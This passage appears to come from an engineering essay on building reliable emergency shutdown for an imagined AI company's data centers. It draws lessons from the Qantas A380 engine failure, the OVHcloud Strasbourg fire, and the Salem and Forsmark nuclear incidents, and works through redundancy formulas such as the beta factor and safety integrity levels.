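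According to the ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013), the disc broke into three main pieces, and debris tore through the wing and the underside of the aircraft, damaging about 650 wires in two bundles. One ran along the front edge of the left wing and the other through the belly fairing, the streamlined cover beneath the fuselage.

Some of the severed wires controlled engine 1, the outer engine on the same wing. The crew lost control of its low-pressure and high-pressure valves, either of which could shut off its fuel. They also lost its fire protection system. An airliner's engine should not stop in flight because a wire breaks, so the valves stayed open when the signal disappeared. This was the right response at 7,000 feet, but it left the crew unable to use the valves to shut down the engine after landing.

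The aircraft landed almost two hours after takeoff. The crew switched off the remaining engines, and all but one of the cockpit displays went blank. When the fire commander outside asked them to shut down engine 1, the first officer answered that they had already switched it off. The commander told him that it was still running, which the crew could not tell from the cockpit.

They switched engine 1 off again, pressed its fire button and tried to discharge its extinguishers. With advice from the airline's maintenance staff, they worked through circuit breakers in the equipment bay and tried to move fuel away from the engine using the aircraft's external refueling panel. Mechanics came and tried other methods. None of this worked. Meanwhile, fuel was leaking from the left wing, and the brakes on that side had passed 900°C. Passengers began to leave after about 50 minutes, through one door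 on the right.

Firefighters sprayed water into the engine's intake but could not deliver enough to stop it. They stopped it with foam about three hours after landing. The airport's emergency service had no procedure for an engine that would not shut down, although the ATSB found several earlier cases. In 1993, a Boeing 747 left a runway in Tahiti and ended up in a lagoon. Water entered the electronics bay in the nose and disabled every control for one engine, which firefighters also had to stop with foam and water. In 2007, an Airbus A340 hit a wall during a ground test in Toulouse, and its cockpit broke away from the cabin. One engine ran for 2 hours and 45 minutes until firefighters drowned it, and another ran for nine hours until its fuel ran out.

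The A380's designers had followed guidance on this kind of engine burst, which called for placing fuel shutoff valves outside the likely path of debris and for duplicating and separating any control wires that had to cross that path. But much of the required safety analysis covered only one fragment of a given size at a time, and Engine 2 threw several large fragments in different directions at once. The ATSB (2013) asked US and European regulators to revise their guidance to reflect the accident.

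The separation did achieve its main purpose. Airbus later reproduced the damage in a simulator, and the ATSB concluded that the aircraft still had enough redundancy to keep operating safely. The designers had sensibly put most of their effort into keeping the aircraft flying, so it could lose a great deal of equipment and still land, but the means of stopping engine 1 had less redundancy.

### The fire in Strasbourg

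A 2021 fire at an OVHcloud data center in Strasbourg, France, came closer to what the imagined company might face, because the firefighters wanted the electricity off and nobody could cut it quickly. The site had two 20,000-volt feeds from the grid, diesel generators and rooms full of lead batteries.

Shortly after midnight on March 10, fire broke out on the ground floor of a building called SBG2. It started almost simultaneously in a set of batteries and in the UPS connected to them, which was in a different room. The wall between the rooms did not make the two independent, because a cable joined them. BEA-RI, the French government's bureau for investigating industrial accidents, had not established the cause when it published its report. This timeline comes from BEA-RI's *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022):

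| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:35 | A fire alarm sounds in the guard's office |
| 00:42 | OVHcloud calls the fire service |
| 00:52 | The fire service alerts the local grid company |
| 00:58 | The order goes out to cut the site's power |
| 00:59 | Firefighters arrive and see electric arcs in the power room |
| 01:13 | OVHcloud staff cut SBG2's backup supplies |
| 01:27 | The grid company's crew arrives |
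| 01:28 | OVHcloud staff cut the backup supplies of the other three working buildings |
| 01:42 | The fire has spread through the whole floor above |
| 01:50 | The grid company cuts both feeds from a substation off the site |
| 02:14 | SBG2, now entirely ablaze, still has current |
| About 02:30 | The site is electrically safe, by BEA-RI's estimate |
| 03:28 | There is no current anywhere on the site |

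BEA-RI doesn't explain the difference between 02:30 and 03:28. The 02:30 estimate matches when firefighters could start using water on a large scale, while 03:28 appears in the chronology of the fire service's response. The cut therefore came either an hour and a half or two and a half hours after the order.

The site had no general cutoff that people could easily reach during a fire. Its own two substations stood near the burning building, and the grid company's crew did not get permission to cut the power there, so the company had to cut it from the next substation upstream. OVHcloud's staff had to disable the generators, which would have started automatically when the grid supply failed. The batteries then kept supplying current for roughly 20 minutes, and nobody at the scene knew precisely how long they would last.

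The local fire service had reached much the same conclusions two months earlier. w.media's *What was the Possible Cause of the OVHcloud Data Centre Fire* (2022) reports that the fire service pointed to the delay in cutting the power and the lack of automatic extinguishers. According to a summary of press coverage posted to the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network engineers, the fire service also found that the site had no general cutoff device and that the grid company's crew had trouble disconnecting the supply.

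The fire hurt nobody, but it destroyed SBG2 and four of the twelve rooms in the building next to it, and took about 3.6 million websites offline.

A faster power cut might not have saved SBG2. The building had openings that let in outside air to cool the servers, and its floors were treated wood. Detectors picked up smoke on every floor within 15 minutes. The only fire hydrant delivered too little water, and a fireboat that could pump much more did not arrive until 02:57. BEA-RI notes that automatic extinguishers could have applied water before the electricity was off, because no firefighter would have been holding a hose.

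OVH told the investigators that it was introducing emergency procedures for cutting the power quickly and had inspected all its sites within four months of the fire. It also pointed out that cutting a data center's power directly affects thousands of customers, which is a reason to decide in advance who may order it.

In the Strasbourg fire, the grid feeds stayed live for 52 minutes after the order to cut them. In a similar fire in Osaka, the imagined company's servers in undamaged buildings might also keep running after such an order.

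### Batteries in Daejeon

Batteries are particularly awkward in a fire because nobody can switch them off. Opening a breaker disconnects a battery from the servers, but the energy stays in the cells, and the cable between the battery and the breaker is still live. In lithium-ion batteries, which are replacing lead-acid ones in many data centers, a cell can also heat itself until neighboring cells catch fire.

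In September 2025, workers at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs computer systems for the South Korean government, were preparing to move lithium-ion UPS batteries when the batteries caught fire. More than 600 government systems went offline. Fewer than 100 burned, and staff shut down most of the others because the fire had damaged the cooling and the servers were at risk of overheating.

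Because of the fire in Daejeon, staff had to shut down hundreds of undamaged systems, and they were still able to. This would have been harder if the controls for those systems had been in the room with the batteries. The fire also destroyed a storage system where civil servants kept their working files, and the government had no full copy elsewhere.

### Where to put the controls

Separate cable routes would have made the most difference at Browns Ferry. If the cables for one set of cooling systems had run through another part of the plant, the operators would probably have kept that set when they lost the other. The aircraft on Flight 32 already had separate routes, but engine 1 is farther out on the wing than engine 2, so every wire to it has to pass engine 2. A third route along the back of the wing might have survived. In Strasbourg, separate control cables would have changed little,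 because the main problem was that nobody could safely reach the switches.

Protecting redundant shutdown equipment from flooding requires separation in height as well as distance. The tsunami at Fukushima disabled several power supplies because the same water could reach them all. A flood could likewise disable two stop panels at opposite ends of a basement.

A control outside the building would have helped most in Strasbourg. If a switch at the site's gate had disconnected both grid feeds and blocked the generators at 00:58, the batteries would have run down at around 01:18. That is more than an hour before BEA-RI estimates the site was safe, and before the fire had spread across the whole floor above. If the switch had also opened the battery breakers, firefighters could have started using more water almost at once, though the hydrant would still have limited the supply. The switch would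 need a lock to stop passersby from using it, and the fire service would need a key.

On Flight 32, a hand-operated fuel valve at engine 1 would have worked even with every wire cut, but someone would have had to approach a running jet engine beside leaking fuel to close it. International guidance tells firefighters to stay at least 7.5 meters from the intake, and they were able to stop the engine from a distance with foam. A data center's outside switch should similarly be far enough from the building that people can use it during a fire.

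A second control point is useful only if it does not depend on the first. At Browns Ferry, the operators could stay in their control room, but many of its controls failed because their cables ran through the fire below. A second panel wired through the same cable spreading room would have failed too. The refueling panel on Flight 32 was a second control point of a sort, but the debris had damaged the fuel system it controlled. In Strasbourg, the upstream substation was a real alternative. The grid company could operate it remotely, and it worked when nobody could use the substations on the site, but it could not cut off the generators or the batteries.

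For the Osaka site, the company could put one stop button near the server room's exit and another in the gatehouse, with a cable that enters the building from the opposite side. Engineers in Dublin could also send a stop command over the network. With these three channels, the company would still be able to stop the system after a fire in a corridor or a flood in one cable duct.

Both shutdown cables would fail in a fire in the switchgear room, because they both end at the breakers there. If heat jams a breaker, none of the shutdown buttons will open it. The company would then have to cut the power on either side of the breaker, upstream at the utility's substation or downstream at the distribution units or racks, if someone can still reach them. The company should put the UPS output breakers in a different room from the main switchgear, so that one fire cannot jam both.

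## How much redundancy helps, in numbers

A second breaker costs money and adds another device that can trip by mistake. Before buying one for every site, the imagined company would want to know how many failed shutdowns it would prevent. Reliability engineers answer such questions with a few short formulas, which work much better for breakers and relays than for software and people.

### One channel

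Suppose the Dublin site has a single stop channel, running from a button to a breaker. Staff test it every T hours and repair any fault they find. The channel's hidden failure rate, written λ (lambda), is the average number of hidden faults per hour that would prevent a shutdown. It excludes faults that become obvious without a test, such as a cut wire to an undervoltage release, which causes a spurious trip.

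The chance that the channel has failed by t hours after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. It therefore rises in a nearly straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. If an emergency is equally likely at any moment between tests, the average probability of failure on demand is half the peak, or λT/2. This is also the average fraction of time for which the protection is missing, as Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

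Suppose λ is 0.000001 per hour and the channel is tested once a year. These are illustrative numbers, not measurements from any AI company. The channel then develops a hidden fault about once in 114 years. T is 8,760 hours and λT/2 is 0.00438, so the shutdown fails on about 0.44 percent of demands, or one in 228, which means the button doesn't work for an average of 38 hours a year.

### Two or three channels

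If the company adds a second channel and lets either one stop the servers (one-out-of-two voting), the shutdown fails only when both are broken. The chance of that is (λt)² at t hours after a test, and its average from zero to T is (λT)²/3.

Squaring the single-channel figure would give (λT)²/4, which is too low. Staff test both channels on the same day, so the chance of being broken peaks for both at the same time, just before the next test.

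If both channels have to agree (two-out-of-two), a fault in either one blocks the shutdown, and the probability of failure doubles to λT. With two-out-of-three voting, faults in any two channels block it. There are three possible pairs, each contributing (λT)²/3, for a total of (λT)².

One-out-of-two voting makes missed shutdowns rarer than two-out-of-two voting does, but it makes spurious trips more common. Let s be the hourly rate at which one channel falsely signals a stop, and R the hours staff need to notice and repair that channel. Under one-out-of-two voting, a false signal from either channel stops the servers, so the spurious trip rate is 2s. Under two-out-of-two, a spurious trip also requires the second channel to give a false signal before the first is repaired. The chance of that is about sR, so the rate is about 2s²R. Ye (2020) derives these formulas and those for other voting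 arrangements in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*.

| Voting | Failure on demand | With λ = 0.000001 and yearly tests | Spurious trips per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | λT/2 | 0.44% | s |
| One out of two | (λT)²/3 | 0.0026% | 2s |
| Two out of two | λT | 0.88% | 2s²R |
| Two out of three | (λT)² | 0.0077% | 6s²R |

On these figures, the second channel makes a failed shutdown about 170 times less likely. But the formulas assume that the channels are identical and fail independently, at a rate that doesn't change with age. They also assume that each test finds every fault and takes no time, and that staff either repair faults immediately or stop the machine until they have.

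Slow repairs alone can spoil the result. Lundteigen and Rausand work through the same two channels with a repair time of one month. If technicians disable both channels while they repair one and the machine keeps running, this adds 0.146 percent to the probability of failure, more than 50 times the 0.0026 percent from hidden faults. If they leave the healthy channel in service, the addition is less than 0.001 percent. (The slides print a higher figure, 0.0037 percent, because the calculation omits a factor that appears in the formula.)

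### The beta factor

The most important assumption is that channels fail independently. Cables that share a duct violate it, as do breakers in a room that catches fire. In 1975 the engineer K.N. Fleming proposed a simple correction that is still the most widely used. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, defines his beta factor, β, as the fraction of a channel's failures that affect all the channels at once. The remaining fraction, 1 − β, affects only one channel at a time.

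The common failures behave like a single extra channel that everything depends on, with a failure rate of βλ. For one-out-of-two voting, the probability of failure on demand becomes:

((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

With a β of 10 percent, independent failures disable both channels on 0.0021 percent of demands and common-cause failures do so on 0.0438 percent, for a total of about 0.046 percent. Adding the second channel now reduces failures by a factor of less than 10, down from about 170, and common causes account for more than 95 percent of the failures that remain.

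Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, writes nearly the same formula as (4/3)P² + βP, where P is the single-channel probability. Because of the βP term, a second channel can't improve on the first by more than a factor of 1/β, however reliable the individual channels are.

| β | Two channels fail on | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0026% of demands | 171-fold |
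| 1% | 0.0069% | 64-fold |
| 5% | 0.024% | 18-fold |
| 10% | 0.046% | 9.5-fold |
| 30% | 0.13% | 3.3-fold |

With a β of 10 percent, adding a third channel of the same kind lowers the figure only from 0.046 to 0.044 percent when any one of the three can stop the servers. The formula for independent channels would give another 150-fold improvement. The company would do better to spend the money on separating the two channels it has.

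Engineers rarely know β from experience, so they usually estimate it with a checklist. The one in IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, has 37 questions on matters such as separation, diversity, training and environment. It gives a β between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and final elements, and between 0.5 and 5 percent for the logic between them. An older checklist, published by Humphreys in 1987, scores eight factors and gives values from 0.1 to 30 percent. It puts the most weight on operating procedures, ahead of physical separation.

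Rausand and Lundteigen find many questions in the IEC checklist ambiguous even for designers, and its scores arbitrary and unexplained. Improving the answers to a few questions may not change β at all. A β of 10 percent is therefore a reasonable, cautious assumption for the company's breakers, but it isn't a measurement.

The beta model is also crude when the channels differ. In that case, engineers commonly apply β to the geometric mean of the channels' failure rates. Suppose a software channel has a failure rate of 0.0001 and a hand-operated breaker has a failure rate of 0.000001. The geometric mean is 0.00001, so a β of 10 percent gives a common failure rate of 0.000001. That equals the breaker's entire failure rate, which would mean that the breaker fails only together with the software. Rausand and Lundteigen warn that this method can give unrealistic results when the rates are far apart,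 as they are here.

### Two out of three

Common causes also nearly eliminate the difference in failure rate between two-out-of-three and one-out-of-two voting. With a β of 10 percent, two-out-of-three voting fails on 0.050 percent of demands and one-out-of-two on 0.046 percent. Without common causes, two-out-of-three failed three times as often. The gap shrinks because the beta model assumes that a common cause disables every channel, whatever the voting rule.

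Two-out-of-three voting still causes far fewer spurious trips than one-out-of-two. Suppose each channel gives a false signal once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), repairs take a day, and 10 percent of false signals come from a cause that affects all the channels. One-out-of-two voting then shuts the site down unnecessarily about once in 6 years, and two-out-of-three about once in 113 years, nearly always from a common cause. Assuming that false signals are completely independent would raise the two-out-of-three figure to an implausible 7,900 years.

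The share of failures due to common causes can differ between failures to shut down and false shutdowns. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* gives the example of a stuck valve actuator, which can keep a valve from closing but can't make it close too early. Published formulas also differ slightly in how they count a common false signal, but not enough to affect the choice of voting arrangement. At a β of 10 percent, they give a false shutdown rate for one-out-of-two voting that is between 1.9 and 2.1 times the rate for one channel.

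Two-out-of-three voting looks like the better design for a site where an unnecessary stop is expensive, provided the company can afford the third channel. However, every stop signal passes through the device that counts the votes, so that device's probability of failure adds to the total and can cancel the benefit of voting.

### Twenty sites that must all stop

Suppose the company grows from three data centers to 20, and a shutdown succeeds only if all 20 stop. If each site has one channel that works on 99.56 percent of demands, and the sites fail independently, the chance that every one stops is 0.99562 to the 20th power, or 91.6 percent. The chance that at least one keeps running is about 8.4 percent.

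So a channel that seems reliable at one site would fail the company in about one emergency in 12. With two channels at each site and a β of 10 percent, that falls to about one in 110. If the two channels were fully independent, it would be about one in 2,000.

The sites may not be independent, since they might use the same model of breaker or receive their commands through the same control plane. If all 20 single channels always failed together, the chance that at least one site kept running would drop from 8.4 to 0.44 percent, but each failure would leave all 20 running and the company with no working shutdown. Independent failures typically leave only one site running, which a technician can visit. Any estimate of the chance of an incomplete shutdown should therefore also give the chance that nothing stops.

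### Monthly tests

With one channel, the probability of failure is proportional to the time between tests, so testing monthly instead of yearly makes a failed shutdown 12 times less likely.

| Arrangement | Yearly tests | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| One site, one channel | 0.44% | 0.037% |
| One site, two independent channels | 0.0026% | 0.00002% |
| One site, two channels, β = 10% | 0.046% | 0.0037% |
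| 20 sites, one channel each: at least one keeps running | 8.4% | 0.73% |
| 20 sites, two channels each, β = 10%: at least one keeps running | 0.91% | 0.073% |

One channel tested monthly protects slightly better than two channels tested yearly. A company that can't afford a second breaker at every site can, at least in theory, get about the same protection by testing the first one more often.

In practice the gain is smaller, because tests miss some faults. For instance, a technician might check that the button sends a signal without letting the breaker open. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook 2010 Edition* (2010), a Norwegian guide to these calculations, includes a separate term for failures that tests don't find. Suppose the test misses a tenth of all faults and the company replaces the equipment every ten years. A single channel then fails on 0.83 percent of demands with yearly tests and 0.47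 percent with monthly ones, so testing 12 times as often cuts the risk by less than half. The company would reduce the risk more by improving the test than by running it more often.

A test can also remove protection while it runs. If technicians disable the only channel for two hours and the servers keep running, monthly tests leave the site unprotected for 0.27 percent of the time. Total unprotected time is then 0.31 percent, compared with 0.46 percent for yearly tests. Under these assumptions, the best interval is about 2,000 hours, or 12 weeks, which gives 0.20 percent. A second channel that stays in service during the test eliminates most of the unprotected time that testing adds.

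With two channels, the company can reduce the probability of failure without extra tests by testing one in January and the other in July. A common fault that disables both then stays hidden for three months on average instead of six, provided that staff who find one channel broken check the other immediately. With a β of 10 percent, the probability of failure falls from 0.046 percent to about 0.023 percent. Lundteigen and Rausand add that staggered tests make the channels less dependent on each other. A technician who makes a mistake while testing both on the same afternoon can disable both.

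### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety functions. For rarely needed functions, such as an emergency shutdown, the level depends on the average probability of failure on demand. The ranges below appear in reference material from two suppliers, itemis and PR electronics.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Illustrative arrangements in this range |
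|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to less than 10% | None of those above for a single site |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to less than 1% | One channel, yearly tests |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to less than 0.1% | Two channels, β = 10%, yearly tests; one channel, monthly tests |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to less than 0.01% | Two independent channels, yearly tests |

A system needs more than a number in the right range to qualify for a level. According to itemis, the ranges cover random hardware failures, and the standard also sets development requirements for each level.

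The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and the International Electrotechnical Commission is working on a third edition. Voting is scheduled to close on November 13, 2026 (IEC, 2026), and the 61508 Association, an industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new edition of the hardware part introduces requirements on common-cause failures.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a voting draft of the general part that may still change, limits how reliable a single safety system can be assumed to be. If the system is rarely needed, its target probability of failing when needed can't be set below 0.001 percent, even if it has several channels. The draft describes this as what relatively complex systems can achieve at present, though simpler ones may do better. In the table of test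 intervals, the figure for two independent channels tested monthly is more than 50 times lower than this limit, so the company should distrust it.

The draft also addresses AI used within a safety system, such as a model that watches agents and triggers the stop. It sorts AI software into three classes and applies to the first, and to the second with additional requirements from another document, but not to the third. The SIL of the hardware that runs a monitoring model is therefore weak evidence that the model will recognize an emergency.

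### What the formulas leave out

A software bug is present from the day of release and does nothing until particular conditions trigger it, so software doesn't wear out at a steady rate and λ has no obvious meaning for it. According to the IEC draft, the probability of such systematic failures generally can't be quantified. Two copies of the same program also share its bugs, as in Google's 2025 outage, so for any such bug β is close to 100 percent and the second copy adds almost no protection. A test result also applies only to the version that staff tested. A stop command that worked on Monday may fail after an update on Tuesday, while a breaker that opened on Monday will very probably still open.

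Human failure can contribute more to the risk than all the hardware. If an engineer has to decide before anything else happens, and fails one time in ten, as HSE typically assumes, a site with one channel fails on 10.4 percent of demands and a site with two on 10.0 percent. Across 20 sites, the second channel makes a larger difference, reducing the chance of an incomplete shutdown from 17.6 to 10.8 percent, but adding breakers cannot bring it below 10 percent. If either of two engineers could start the shutdown alone, the chance of human failure would fall to 1 percent, provided they judged independently. They probably wouldn't, since both would be looking at the same dashboard and worrying about the same customers.

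The formulas also assume that emergencies happen at random, regardless of the state of the equipment. In Strasbourg, the fire that made a shutdown necessary also kept people away from the switches. A yearly average is little help in such a case, because engineers need the probability that the channel works during a fire. They can model a fire or flood as a separate event that disables particular channels, but they need a rough estimate of how often it will happen.

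Deliberate interference breaks the same assumption more severely. An intruder who wants to prevent a shutdown can choose when to disable both channels, so multiplying their failure rates doesn't give the probability that both will fail. The IEC draft requires engineers to consider malevolent actions when they analyze hazards, but it leaves the protective measures to security standards.

Even for plain hardware, the company probably doesn't know its failure rates. With 20 sites and two channels at each, a λ of 0.000001 would produce about one failed channel every three years. If the company found no failures in three years of yearly tests, the true rate could still be nearly three times as high, at 95 percent confidence. β is much harder to measure, because even if it were 10 percent, the company would see a common-cause failure only about once in 57 years. The nuclear industry pools its records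 to deal with this problem, and an international exchange of data on common-cause failures has operated since 1994.

It is unclear whether any AI developer keeps such records for its shutdown system or has published figures from them. A useful disclosure would include the number of tests and failures, the interval between tests, and the services the channels share. Outsiders would learn very little from a failure probability alone, because it could be off by a factor of 20 if the developer had left out common causes.

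## Failures that disable every channel at once

Two stop channels can have separate cables, rooms and power supplies and still fail on the same day because one technician serviced both breakers badly. The beta factor estimates how often such common-cause failures happen but does not identify their likely sources. *Common Cause Failures* (2005), a set of course notes on data center reliability, lists causes such as poor fuel, manufacturing flaws, faulty maintenance procedures and human error. In an AI service, shared software and credentials can also cause these failures.

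Shutdown channels that fail together often share a weakness for years, and an emergency may be the first event to expose it.

### Two stuck breakers at Salem

Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant had two reactor trip breakers in series. The current that held up the control rods passed through both, so opening either one would drop the rods into the core and stop the chain reaction. Each breaker had an undervoltage device, which opened it when voltage was lost, and a shunt trip, which opened it when voltage was applied. According to *Salem Restart Status Report* (Dircks, 1983), the automatic protection system operated only the undervoltage devices. The manual switch in the control room operated both kinds of device.

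On February 22, 1983, the reactor was starting up and had reached 20 percent power when an electrical board lost power. Alarms went off, and the water level in the steam generators fell quickly. The crew assessed the plant for 20 to 30 seconds before the supervisor ordered a manual shutdown. The operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back. At almost the same moment, the protection system detected the low water and signaled both breakers to open, but neither opened. The manual switch opened them about three seconds later, according to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*.

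The automatic and manual shutdown signals came so close together that nobody noticed the automatic one had failed. The plant's staff investigated why the crew had used the manual switch, but they overlooked the faulty breakers and restarted the reactor.

On February 25, at 12 percent power, the water fell too low and both breakers again failed to respond to the automatic signal. This time the crew took 25 seconds to shut the reactor down by hand. Lights on the control panels showed that the protection system was signaling for a shutdown, but Dircks reports that the operators did not understand or trust the lights. They acted on their own reading of the plant's condition and realized about half an hour later that the protection system had failed. The next day, questions from NRC inspectors led the owner to reexamine a computer printout from February 22, which revealed the first failure four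 days after it happened.

The NRC analysis estimates a 0.23 percent chance that each event would have led to core damage. It assumes that operators fail to shut the reactor down by hand one time in ten. The estimate may be too high because the model does not account for the reactor's low power.

In the same analysis, the modeled chance of one breaker failing on an ordinary demand is 0.15 percent. If it fails, the other has a 19 percent chance of failing too, so both fail on about 0.028 percent of demands. If the breakers failed independently, both would fail on about 0.0002 percent of demands, less than a hundredth as often.

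### What the two breakers had in common

In both breakers, the latch inside the undervoltage device stuck. NRC staff found several likely contributors, including dirt, wear, lack of lubrication, and corrosion from the wrong lubrication in January 1983. They thought the effects had added up, with wear from frequent use the most probable cause. They could not be sure, because soon after the second failure someone lubricated all but one of the failed devices, and those then worked. The remaining one was damaged before the experts could inspect it.

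The January work at the Salem nuclear plant shows how one repair job can affect every channel. After a breaker at Unit 2 failed to open on January 6, a representative of Westinghouse, the manufacturer, supervised the cleaning, lubrication and adjustment of the undervoltage devices on that breaker and on all of Unit 1's breakers. The plant had no written maintenance procedure for the breakers and had done no preventive maintenance on them since installation. The breakers were missing from the list that staff used to identify safety equipment, so the work order described the job as unrelated to safety and the quality assurance department never reviewed it.

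Every month, plant staff opened one of the two breakers with its undervoltage device, so they tested each device every two months. They also opened the breakers every week with the shunt trips, but these tests could not detect a stuck undervoltage latch. Repeated operation probably helped wear the latches out. Both breakers opened properly during reactor shutdowns on February 20, two days before they both failed.

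Redundancy also made earlier warnings easier to tolerate. The same kind of breaker had failed at four other US plants, but only one of the pair had failed each time, so the other still shut down the reactor. The NRC had issued warnings in 1971 and 1981, and Westinghouse had issued two in 1974. When one of two breakers fails, the failure is harmless, but it is also an alarming sign that the other may fail too, since both are probably the same age and have been maintained the same way. If a breaker seizes in Dublin, the imagined company should test the ones in Ohio and Osaka that day.

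### Operating both trip devices automatically

The shunt trip saved Salem, although the plant's safety analysis gave it no credit and NRC rules did not require it to be safety grade. NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) directed owners of all pressurized water reactors with trip breakers to make the automatic shutdown signal operate the shunt trip too. (ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram," a disturbance during which the reactor fails to shut down automatically.) The document also required a review after every unplanned shutdown, tests after maintenance, and better records of which equipment mattered for safety.

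With this change, one signal removes voltage from the undervoltage device and applies voltage to the shunt trip. If the undervoltage latch sticks, the shunt trip opens the breaker. If the control supply fails, the shunt trip cannot work, but the undervoltage device still opens the breaker.

This design was tested by accident within weeks, when four trip breakers at the San Onofre plant in California failed to open as their undervoltage devices lost voltage during tests on March 3 and 8, 1983. San Onofre's protection system already operated both the undervoltage devices and the shunt trips. All the shunt trips worked, so NRC's *Bulletin 83-04* (1983) concluded that a real signal would still have shut down either reactor. These breakers came from General Electric, not Westinghouse, but both companies' undervoltage devices had mechanical linkages that could bind. Buying the second breaker from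 another manufacturer would therefore have given less protection than one might expect.

The remedy has two limits. Both devices open the same breaker, so neither helps if the breaker's main contacts weld together or its mechanism jams. Also, once one signal operates both devices, a successful shutdown no longer proves that both work. The NRC told plants to test the undervoltage device separately from the shunt trip for this reason. If the imagined company fits both devices to its breakers, a technician who presses the stop button and sees the breaker open knows only that at least one device worked.

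### One surge at Forsmark

At 1:20 p.m. on July 25, 2006, a maintenance error caused a short circuit in the 400,000-volt switchyard outside Unit 1 of the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. Breakers should have isolated it almost instantly. According to *Disturbances in the European Nuclear Power Plant Safety Related Electrical Systems* (Duchac and Noël, 2011), they took much longer, and the voltage from the plant's generators jumped to 118 percent of normal. The surge traveled into the plant's own wiring and disabled two of the reactor's four backup supplies and, through them, two of its four emergency generators.

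Forsmark had four sets of safety equipment, labeled A to D, each with its own uninterruptible power supply (UPS) and diesel generator. Inside a UPS, one converter turns alternating current into direct current and charges the battery, and another turns direct current back into alternating current for the equipment. In sets A and B, the second converter shut itself down before the first, according to the European Nuclear Society. The batteries were still charged but could no longer power the equipment.

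All four diesels started, but those in sets A and B didn't connect to the plant because their speed controls drew power from the two failed UPSs. The designers had powered each diesel's controls from the UPS in its own set, which kept the sets separate but made each diesel depend on the supply it was meant to back up. The plant also didn't switch promptly to a second grid connection, because someone had wired a new protective device incorrectly and the tests after its installation hadn't revealed the mistake.

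The reactor shut down automatically, and the other two sets kept working. Each could provide half the capacity needed in the worst accident the plant was designed for, so the two together were just enough. Some control room displays had gone blank. After 22 minutes, operators reconnected outside power by hand, and after about 45 they confirmed that the reactor was stable, according to *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007), a report by Sweden's two nuclear regulators, SKI and SSI. The regulators classified the event as level 2 on the seven-level international scale.

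Nobody has fully explained why C and D survived. Duchac and Noël say the reason is unknown. An expert at KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, similarly concluded in *Statement of opinion of the final report by AEG Power supply systems* (2006) that the UPS supplier's account did not fully explain why two of the four units had failed. Since two of four identical units failed under the same surge, all four were probably close to their limit, and the outcome is poor evidence that two would survive another time.

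The plant's safety analysis had considered a loss of outside power combined with the loss of one set. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of OECD/NEA Country Regulatory Responses to the Forsmark-1 Event* (2011) notes that the real event was worse. It also describes how modernization can weaken old designs, as when plants replaced rotating motor-generator sets, which were robust but needed a lot of maintenance, with less robust electronic UPSs.

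One reactor of very similar design had already stopped powering its diesels' speed controls from the UPSs, but Duchac and Noël think the staff at Forsmark probably didn't know. According to the Nordic power exchange, Nord Pool (2006), the Swedish regulator required the plant to protect the battery-backed supplies against surges, secure the diesels' electricity and keep the control room displays working during a power loss before it would allow a restart.

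The imagined company's Ohio site has UPSs on paths A and B, and they are probably the same model. A surge that shut them all down would stop most of the servers, which the company wouldn't want. It would be worse if a rack had its own batteries but the central UPSs powered the network switches and shunt trips used to stop it. After the surge, the rack would still be running, and the company would have lost its remote controls and at least some of its breakers' trip devices.

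### The single-failure criterion

Salem satisfied the single-failure criterion, the best-known rule for redundant safety equipment in nuclear plants. Under this rule, a system must still be able to do its job if any one component fails. If either of Salem's breakers had failed alone, the other would have dropped the control rods.

US regulations define a single failure as an occurrence that stops a component from performing its safety function, and they count several failures caused by one occurrence as a single failure. By this definition, the surge at Forsmark was one failure that disabled two UPSs and two diesels, and an analyst who knew the UPSs' weakness would have had to include the surge. But the criterion provides no way to discover that weakness. It also fits Salem poorly, where wear and neglect had gradually damaged two latches and no single occurrence had broken both.

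The regulators knew about this gap. The appendix that contains the definition, in the copy published by CustomsMobile, also tells designers to consider "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements." That describes Salem well, but the instruction is much vaguer than telling a designer to remove one component and see what happens. NRC's *Item C-13* lists several kinds of failure that can't be predicted with the criterion, including those in which one failure causes the next and failures of a sensor used for both ordinary control and protection.

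In 2005, an NRC advisory committee credited the criterion with encouraging a systematic search for weak points and generally producing robust designs. But it concluded from operating experience and risk analysis that the criterion had not always assured adequate reliability, partly because of common causes and support system failures. This seems right. The imagined company should check that no single part can block a shutdown, since its login service in Ohio would fail that check. But passing would address only the easier part of the problem, because a common cause could still disable every channel at once.

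US regulators partly covered the other half with diversity. A rule on reactors that fail to shut down automatically, also reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires every boiling water reactor to have equipment that stops the pumps circulating water through the core. Slower circulation leaves more steam in the core, which reduces the reactor's power without any control rod moving. These reactors also have a system that injects a boron solution, which absorbs neutrons and stops the reaction. Both methods still work if a control rod sticks or a breaker latch is worn.

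### The aviation rule and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators base their requirements on the consequences of a failure. In August 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised 14 CFR 25.1309, the main US rule for large airplanes. The rule now sets two requirements for a catastrophic failure condition, broadly one that would cause multiple deaths and usually the loss of the airplane. The condition must be extremely improbable, which the accompanying guidance, Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. It also must not result from a single failure, however unlikely. Before the revision, the ban on single failures was in the FAA's guidance, while the rule itself required only that such conditions be extremely improbable.

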